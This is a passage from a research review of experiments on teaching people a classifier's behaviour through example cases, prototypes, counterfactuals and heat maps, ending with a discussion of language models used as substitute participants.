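For the tones and lines, the students knew which quality to judge, and starting with easy cases made no significant difference to their test scores. For the demons, they had to discover that only horn height determined the type, although eye size, lightness and the presence of a nose also varied. Students who saw only hard cases were still guessing after 480 demons. When Pashler and Mozer increased the difference in horn height so that this group could learn something too, the students who had started with exaggerated cases still did better. In a later task about colours, the advantage disappeared once the students no longer received feedback.

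These experiments support the idea that clear cases help people find the feature that matters. An officer who already knows that f uses income may therefore need no clear cases before seeing the pair at the cut-off. However, the demon task both added irrelevant differences and withheld the relevant feature, so the comparison doesn't show how much difficulty each change caused.

### A learner with limited memory

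Boundary cases can also be a poor choice when only one feature varies. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, start from a model in which people classify a new case by recalling earlier examples that resemble it. The probability that the learner answers "yes" is

(k + Y)^γ / ((k + Y)^γ + (k + N)^γ)

Here Y is the total similarity of the new case to the "yes" examples and N is its total similarity to the "no" examples. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls exponentially with distance. The constant k represents irrelevant memories, which weaken the influence of the examples. The exponent γ represents how much the learner can recall before deciding. When γ is high, she almost always chooses the class with the greater total similarity. When it is low, she often recalls too few examples to tell which total is greater, so her answers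 are noisy.

Patil and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment with people and got a γ of about 4.8. To represent a learner with practically unlimited memory, they made γ ten times as high.

To see the effect, let lines have lengths from 0 to 1, and let those above 0.5 count as long. The learner has seen ten long lines of one length and ten short lines of another. With the settings for people, her probability of correctly calling a new line long is:

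| New line | Examples at 0.435 and 0.565 | Examples at 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 71% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 98% |

The examples near the boundary are nearly as similar to a long line as to a short one, so the learner often recalls the wrong example. Moving them outwards lowers accuracy slightly close to the boundary but raises it a lot elsewhere. With the higher γ, all four probabilities exceed 99%, so the choice of examples hardly matters.

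A computer then searched for the 20 examples that would give the lowest expected error on 60 lines of all lengths. For the learner with limited memory, the best set put the examples of each class in a clump far from the boundary. For the other learner, many sets were equally good, because only the innermost pair mattered and it needed only to be symmetrical about the boundary.

Patil and colleagues tested four teaching sets on 600 people recruited online: clumps of lines far from the boundary, clumps near it, lines spaced evenly outwards from it, and random lines. Participants classified 20 lines with feedback and then 60 without. In the test and in the random set, longer lines were more likely to be labelled long but were not always labelled that way, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6% of the time. The limited-memory model predicted error rates of 24.5% for the far clumps, 26.1%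 for the evenly spaced lines, 33.2% for the random lines and 39.7% for the near clumps.

People's results followed the same pattern. They did significantly better with the far clumps and the evenly spaced lines than with the other two sets, and there was no significant difference between the far clumps and the evenly spaced lines. They did worst with the near clumps, significantly worse even than with the random lines. 97% of the participants could tell which of the two lines closest to the boundary was longer, so poor eyesight wasn't the reason.

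In the reviews NIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the designed sets had outperformed only one set of ordinary examples, the random one, which isn't enough to show that they are optimal for people. The random set also had inconsistent labels, which may have made learning harder. This doesn't affect the comparison between typical and boundary cases, because the near clumps and far clumps had equally consistent labels. People also learned well from evenly spaced lines, which suggests that examples don't all have to be extreme.

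Easy cases didn't help in Pashler and Mozer's experiment with lines, but their test contained only hard lines, for which the model predicts no benefit from far examples. Their students also had 480 training trials instead of 20. An officer who has to predict f's decisions on all kinds of applications is in the same position as Patil and colleagues' participants, while one who handles only close cases might be better off with boundary cases.

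### From clear cases to the boundary

*Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* (Basu and Christensen, 2013) describes experiments that taught people to distinguish safe from poisonous mushrooms in computer drawings. In a pilot with 13 people and three mushroom features, those who trained on the mushrooms closest to the boundary scored 53.6%, hardly better than guessing, while those who trained on randomly chosen mushrooms scored 71.7% (p = 0.001 for the difference). Participants complained bitterly about the boundary cases, and the researchers dropped them from the main experiment.

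In the main experiment, a weighted sum of stem width, stem height, cap width and cap height determined each mushroom's label. Of the 90 people who signed up, 54 finished. Each learned one rule from 30 random mushrooms and another through one of four teaching methods, and took a 20-mushroom test after each rule.

| Method | People | Change in score compared with random examples | p |
|---|---|---|---|
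| Show how difficult each example is | 13 | −9 points | 0.12 |
| Choose examples from the person's weak areas | 14 | −5 points | 0.43 |
| Show difficulty and start with easy examples | 16 | +8 points | 0.08 |
| All of these together | 11 | +12 points | 0.007 |

A program used each person's answers to estimate which kinds of mushroom they had mastered and so find their weak areas. On its own, this method tended to choose hard examples, and people then did worse even on the easiest test mushrooms. It helped only when combined with a limit on difficulty that rose steadily until the twentieth example. With both in place, average scores rose from 61% to 73%.

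Only 11 people tried this combination, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Basu and Christensen also did not test the easy start without the difficulty display, and the display itself may have been harmful.

Neither of the earlier explanations fits this result exactly. Past examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. There were no irrelevant features to eliminate, since all four contributed to the label. Participants had to discover how much each feature counted. Clear cases probably help with this because they show roughly which shapes are safe and which are poisonous. Two mushrooms close to the boundary, however, can look quite different and still be nearly tied.

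It is also unclear whether the order itself helps. In Basu and Christensen's experiment and in the demon task, people who started with easy cases also saw more easy cases overall, so the mix may have mattered more than the order. Patil and colleagues showed their lines in random order and left order to later work. A cleaner test would show two groups the same examples, ordered from easy to hard for one group and shuffled for the other.

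Teaching could also start at the boundary with two cases that differ only in the relevant feature. In Khan and colleagues' formula, c is then zero from the start, so the boundary pair is best even with many irrelevant features. A refused applicant and a counterfactual that changes only her income form such a pair, and an officer who sees them side by side doesn't have to remember one while looking at the other. The mushroom pilot didn't test this, because its examples were chosen for closeness to the boundary, not for similarity to each other.

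## Experiments with explanations by example

When the labels come from a trained model, people already have expectations about its answers, and examples have to correct the wrong ones. Most experiments on this ask people to predict the model's answers after seeing a few examples. Others ask people to decide when to rely on a model, or use explanations to teach a subject such as bird identification.

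### Bayesian teaching of an image classifier

In the experiment with barns and flagpoles, people without an explanation expected ResNet-50 to choose the category they saw themselves. Yang and colleagues tested whether an explanation could change this expectation. For each photograph, they selected four training images, two from each category, that made a simulated learner likely to give the same answer as ResNet-50. One group saw these images with heat maps, which marked the parts of each picture most likely to lead the simulated learner to that answer. Nobody received feedback during the test.

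| | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 66 |
| Correct when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanation made people more suspicious of the classifier. This raised their overall score because the classifier got two thirds of the test photographs wrong. If the same rates held for an ordinary mix of photographs, the explanation would lower the overall score for any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time, though an auditor looking for errors might still want it.

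Most of the explanations' effect seems to have come from the heat maps. The full experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions, which combined examples, heat maps and category names in different ways. People who saw examples did not do significantly better than people who saw none, either when the classifier was right (p = 0.11) or when it was wrong (p = 0.49). Heat maps raised scores when the classifier was wrong and lowered them when it was right.

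People who saw the example sets that worked best for the simulated learner outscored people who saw comparison sets, but only when the classifier was right. The researchers had picked the comparison sets to cover the whole range from misleading to helpful, so the result doesn't show how the best sets would compare with prototypes or with images picked at random.

Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from four pictures. If the classifier is right, knowing the breed is then enough to predict its answer. So the examples may have taught people more about dog breeds than about how the classifier works.

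ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and newer classifiers may make fewer and different mistakes, so the size of the improvement might not be the same with them. People's habit of expecting a classifier to agree with them probably depends less on which model is used.

### Fitting the examples to the user

Instead of using one simulated learner for everybody, the method in *I-CEE* adapts the examples to each user:

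1. A program finds concepts, such as colour or shape, in the classifier's internal representation.
2. The user labels some images, and the program estimates how much she relies on each concept.
3. The program simulates her and picks the images where adding a heat map most lowers her confidence in the label the classifier gives.

The third step draws on educational research, which has found that people learn most from corrections to errors they were confident about. In a simulation with coloured shapes, one user sorted only by colour and another only by shape. The user who sorted by colour learned the classifier's labels much better from examples chosen for that user than from examples chosen for the other.

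The researchers then compared the method with Bayesian teaching on 100 people, 50 for each method. Participants had to predict how a classifier labels four kinds of bird and four kinds of road sign. They saw 20 images with labels and heat maps and then answered 15 questions. With road signs, those taught by the new method scored 11.5% higher (p = 0.007). With birds, the scores did not differ significantly. On the six bird pictures that the classifier got wrong, the scores were 46.3% and 40.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

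The researchers fixed one simulated user in advance, who could tell apart only two of the four classes. They had participants study two classes first, so that they would think like this user. The program didn't estimate what each participant knew, so the experiment was not a full test of personal tailoring.

The result with road signs may also have a simpler cause. According to *I-CEE*, the images from Bayesian teaching showed the important features of only two of the four classes. Requiring informative examples of every class might have fixed this without any model of the user. The experiment also lacked a group that saw random examples and a group that got no explanation, so it can't show how much either method helped.

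### Boolean rules over letters

An experiment with pictures of letters came closer to testing a teaching set in the strict sense. The researchers trained a neural network on pictures in which letters could appear rotated or resized. Each picture's label depended on which letters it contained, according to a Boolean rule built from "and", "or" and "not". Under the rule "A and not B", for example, a picture with only an A is labelled "yes" and a picture with both letters is labelled "no".

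The researchers measured a picture's complexity by the number of letters in it, and chose sets of pictures that balanced complexity against how well a learner would learn the network's behaviour. Their model of the learner used Karnaugh maps, a standard tool for simplifying Boolean expressions, to rank rules. In tests, people found the right rule more often from the selected pictures than from random ones.

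They also examined what happens when people know in advance which letters matter. Two of the three pairwise comparisons between groups showed significant differences (p = 0.001 and p = 0.03), and the third did not (p = 0.07). People who know which letters matter don't have to search for the relevant feature, and that search made the cartoon demons so hard to learn.

The experiment supports choosing examples using a model of the learner, at least when that model is roughly right. But the researchers knew the rule behind the labels and could describe the competing rules, advantages that a bank explaining its loan classifier does not have.

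### Learning when to rely on an AI

A person who works with a model may only need to know when it is likely to be right, not to predict every answer it gives. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose teaching examples for this purpose. Their examples have to show whether the model's answers are correct, so the true answers matter here as well as the model's.

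They assume that a person draws a lesson from each example and applies it to cases that resemble it closely enough. If a new case resembles none of the examples, she goes by her old habits. A greedy program repeatedly adds the example, together with the range of cases its lesson should cover, that most reduces her expected errors. Each lesson then has four steps:

1. The person answers a question or lets the AI answer it.
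2. She learns the correct answer and what the AI said.
3. She sees two further cases that mark the limits of the lesson, one where it still holds and one where it no longer does.
4. She writes down the lesson in her own words.

The pair in the third step works much like a semi-factual and a counterfactual. It shows how far to generalise, which a single example doesn't.

The experiment used questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so the researchers knew exactly what the lessons should be. They recruited 150 people online, 50 for each of three conditions. One group studied nine examples chosen by the new method. A second group studied examples chosen with LIME, which picks out the words that matter most to a prediction. The third group had no lesson but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer to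 each test question before deciding whether to use it.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. The scores in the first three rows measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | New method | LIME examples | No lesson, AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
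| Score when people used the AI's answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |
| People who wrote the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | no lessons |

The AI alone would have scored 46.7. The new method helped people recognise questions they could answer better themselves, but they still relied on the AI too often when it was wrong. Overall, they did about as well as people who had no lesson but could see the AI's answers. If showing those answers has no drawback, the lesson may add little.

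Those who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group (p = 0.01). This may mean the lessons worked when people understood them, but careful readers would probably both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. The comparison with LIME also doesn't isolate the effect of how examples are chosen, because the LIME group didn't see the two cases that mark the limits of a lesson. The LIME group also solved only half of their 18 examples and just looked at the rest.

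Mozannar and colleagues compared their method with k-medoids prototypes only on simulated learners, who learned faster from the new method. These learners generalised as the method assumes, so the result is weak evidence about people. The simulations are better evidence about what information the teacher needs. With 30 examples and full information about the learner, a looser version of the method came within 6.4 percentage points of ideal reliance on the AI. The gap was 13.5 points without information about which questions the learner could answer herself, and 16.7 with no teaching. The program also lacked this information in the experiment with people, so a teacher that had it might have helped them more.

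### Counterfactuals as feedback

Counterfactuals can also be used to correct learners' mistakes. In an experiment with 26 graduate students of machine learning, each session taught two bird species, with nine pictures for practice and five for the test. When a student chose the wrong species during practice, one version of the program showed only that the answer was wrong. Another added a heat map of the area that most influenced an image classifier. A third showed a picture of each species and highlighted the areas that would have to be swapped for the classifier to predict the other species.

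The average test scores were 71.09% without an explanation, 74.29% with heat maps and 78.77% with counterfactuals. The order is encouraging, but the advantage of counterfactuals did not reach the usual 95% confidence level. The level was 87% for the comparison with no explanation and 51% for the comparison with heat maps. In a smaller trial with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, the scores were 61.7% without an explanation and 72.4% with counterfactuals.

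The students had to name the bird, not predict the classifier's label. The classifier, a version of the 2014 network VGG-16, was right about 79% of the time, so the two tasks usually but not always had the same answer. A student could learn to identify birds from the highlighted areas without learning which birds the classifier confuses.

In another experiment, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), Warren and colleagues taught people about blood alcohol using counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither, then asked them to predict new cases. People scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. Counterfactuals added less than five percentage points, even though the labels came from a known formula, which is simpler and more regular than most trained classifiers.

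### Adding counterfactuals to prototypes

If prototypes and counterfactuals make up for each other's weaknesses, people should do better with both. *XAI for Time Series Classification* reports an experiment with 65 volunteers, all students or researchers in informatics. One group saw three prototypes of each class. A second group also saw a counterfactual for each prototype. A third group could also change any point of the curve and see how the classifier's label, its confidence and the counterfactual changed.

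Each curve covered 24 hours and showed the power demand of Italian households, the number of pedestrians on a street in Melbourne's Chinatown, or the demand at a car charging station. People then predicted the classifier's labels for ten real curves per dataset without being able to look back at the examples.

| | Italian households | Chinatown | Car charging | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
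| With counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| With counterfactuals and free inspection | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The extra material didn't help, and it may have done harm. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and most of it comes from the car-charging data. On the other two datasets together, the groups were only about one percentage point apart. The car-charging classifier was also poor. It matched the true labels only 57% of the time, whereas always answering "weekday" would have been right for about 74% of the curves. Because the classifier had learned so little, its decision boundary may be rather arbitrary, which would make a few counterfactuals hard to understand.

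The researchers suggest another reason why free inspection didn't help. A rule of thumb from the prototypes may work for about 80% of the test curves, but someone who experiments with the tool finds cases where the rule fails and may drop it without finding a better one. All three groups also spent about 16 minutes on the whole task, so the people with the most to study took no extra time.

The choice of test curves may also have affected the results. The counterfactuals and the curves people made for themselves were partly artificial, whereas every test curve was real. Someone who learned exactly where the label changes on artificial curves had little chance to use that knowledge. A test with more cases close to the decision boundary might have favoured counterfactuals.

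### More confident but hardly more accurate

Martí-Pérez and colleagues supplemented prototypes with rules that a language model had written from them. Across both datasets, their 20 participants agreed with the classifier in 78.4% of cases with prototypes alone and 86.1% with the rules added. Thirteen people did better with the rules, three did worse and four did equally well (p = 0.017).

Each person had the rules for only one of the two datasets, so these comparisons mix the effect of the rules with the difference between datasets. Most of the improvement came from Chinatown, the easier dataset.

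Participants' confidence rose on both datasets, including by almost one and a half points on a five-point scale on ECG200, where accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%. Overall, participants also rated explanations with rules higher than those without, at 3.70 versus 2.75 out of five. Researchers relying on such ratings would have concluded that the rules worked.

The gap matters because people use their own confidence to decide what to check. Suppose a loan officer predicts 100 of f's decisions, then runs f on the cases she is unsure about. With prototypes alone, she makes 23 wrong predictions. She is unsure about 40 cases, which include 15 of her errors, so eight errors remain after she checks. With the rules, she makes 21 wrong predictions, but she is unsure about only ten cases, which include four of her errors, so 17 remain. That is about twice as many as with prototypes alone, even though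 her initial predictions were slightly better.

This would not happen if her confidence rose only where she was right. To test for that, an experiment would have to compare confidence on right and wrong answers, because average confidence combines the two. Ideally, it would also let people check the cases they doubt.

In the interviews, participants mostly complained that the rules were vague near the decision boundary. People can feel they understand a vague rule but still apply it differently from the classifier. Familiarity with time-series plots correlated with better scores (r = 0.51), whereas general experience with machine learning made little difference.

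The opposite problem may have occurred with the free-inspection tool. If someone discovers that her rule of thumb often fails and abandons it, a score that counts only right answers may fall, even though she has learned something true about the classifier and will probably trust her predictions less.

### Why the results do not rank the three methods

None of these experiments gave one group a teaching set, another prototypes and a third counterfactuals for the same classifier. Comparing scores across the experiments can't replace such a test, because the scores measure different things.

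| Experiment | What counted as a correct answer | Score from guessing | Score without an explanation | Score with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The classifier's label, with many errors in the test | 50% | 50% | 55%, with heat maps |
| Bird species | The true species | 50% | 71% | 79%, with counterfactuals |
| Three time-series datasets | The classifier's label | 50% | Not tested | 70% with prototypes, 66% with counterfactuals added |

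The highest score, 79%, doesn't show that counterfactuals work best, because the students in that experiment were naming birds and reached 71% without any explanation. The improvements over no explanation aren't comparable either, because Yang and colleagues filled their test with photographs on which people's first guess was likely to be wrong.

The other experiments don't settle it either. The MMD-critic pilot had no classifier, the participants who saw comparables estimated true prices, and the learners in the lesson on charging sessions were language models.

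A direct comparison would have to give each group the same amount of material. Adding a counterfactual to every prototype doubles the number of labelled curves, so a fair alternative would be twice as many prototypes. The test would need separate scores for typical cases, cases near the decision boundary and cases the classifier gets wrong, because each method could work better on a different kind. It should also include a group that sees randomly chosen examples, to show whether selecting them helps at all.

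Such an experiment would also need about 1,250 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% correct, and more if each person answers several questions. The groups in the time-series experiment gave between 480 and 680.

### Language models as substitute participants

Language models could supply thousands of answers cheaply. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 of them, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on adaptations of five earlier experiments with people. They tested only whether the models would rank the explanations from most to least helpful in the same order as people did, and didn't expect the scores themselves to match.

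Their argument is that a bad thermometer can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. Let m₁ and m₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the language model's scores exceed them. The order is certain to stay the same if

|e₁ − e₂| < |m₁ − m₂|

In the experiment on blood alcohol, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 59.0% without an explanation. If a language model scored 80% and 77% in the same conditions, its scores would be 16.4 and 18 points too high. These errors differ by only 1.6 points, less than the 4.6-point gap between the human scores, so the model would also score higher with counterfactuals.

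For this experiment, 13 of the 14 models ordered the three explanations in a way that correlated positively with people's order, and eight matched it exactly. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because three explanations have only six possible orders, so a random order would correlate positively half the time and match exactly one time in six. The models are also related to one another, so they aren't 14 independent tests.

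The models' task also differed slightly from the people's. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the models had already learned the formula for blood alcohol, so they replaced it with an invented rule about five unnamed features. All models received five labelled cases, and in the counterfactual condition they also received five altered versions with the opposite label. Having ten labelled cases instead of five may have helped them, even if the extra cases had not been counterfactuals.

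Models that agreed with people in one experiment did not always agree with them in another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for teaching with counterfactuals and for an experiment on relying on an AI, but both gave an order that correlated negatively with the human one in a task where people used explanations to improve a classifier. The newest model was also not necessarily the best stand-in for people, since GPT-5 mini agreed with them more closely overall than GPT-5.5 did.

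More answers don't solve this. With 100 answers, the models' rankings matched about 93% of the pairwise orderings from their full data, and with 300 about 97%. So the rankings stabilize quickly, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human one.

Kenny and colleagues recommend language models as a complement to tests with people, and find the models most reliable when explanations differ in kind and have very different effects. Teaching sets and prototypes both look like labelled cases to the learner, and their effects may differ by only a few points. A language model is most likely to misrank explanations this similar. None of the five experiments involved teaching sets or prototypes, so there is no direct evidence that a model would rank them correctly.

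Martí-Pérez and colleagues used a language model only to screen rules before showing them to people. On the two datasets where they also tested people, the model's results went in the same direction as people's. The rules raised the model's agreement with the classifier from 70% to 97% on Chinatown and didn't raise it on ECG200.

A third dataset, UMD, shows how screening could go wrong. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The language model, GPT-5.1, agreed with the classifier on only 38% of the curves after seeing the prototypes, and on 92% with the rules. People who saw only prototypes in an earlier experiment had scored 96%, so the rules could have raised their score by at most four points, compared with 54 for the language model. A researcher who relied on the language model would have rejected the prototypes alone as useless, although people had learned almost everything they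 needed from them.
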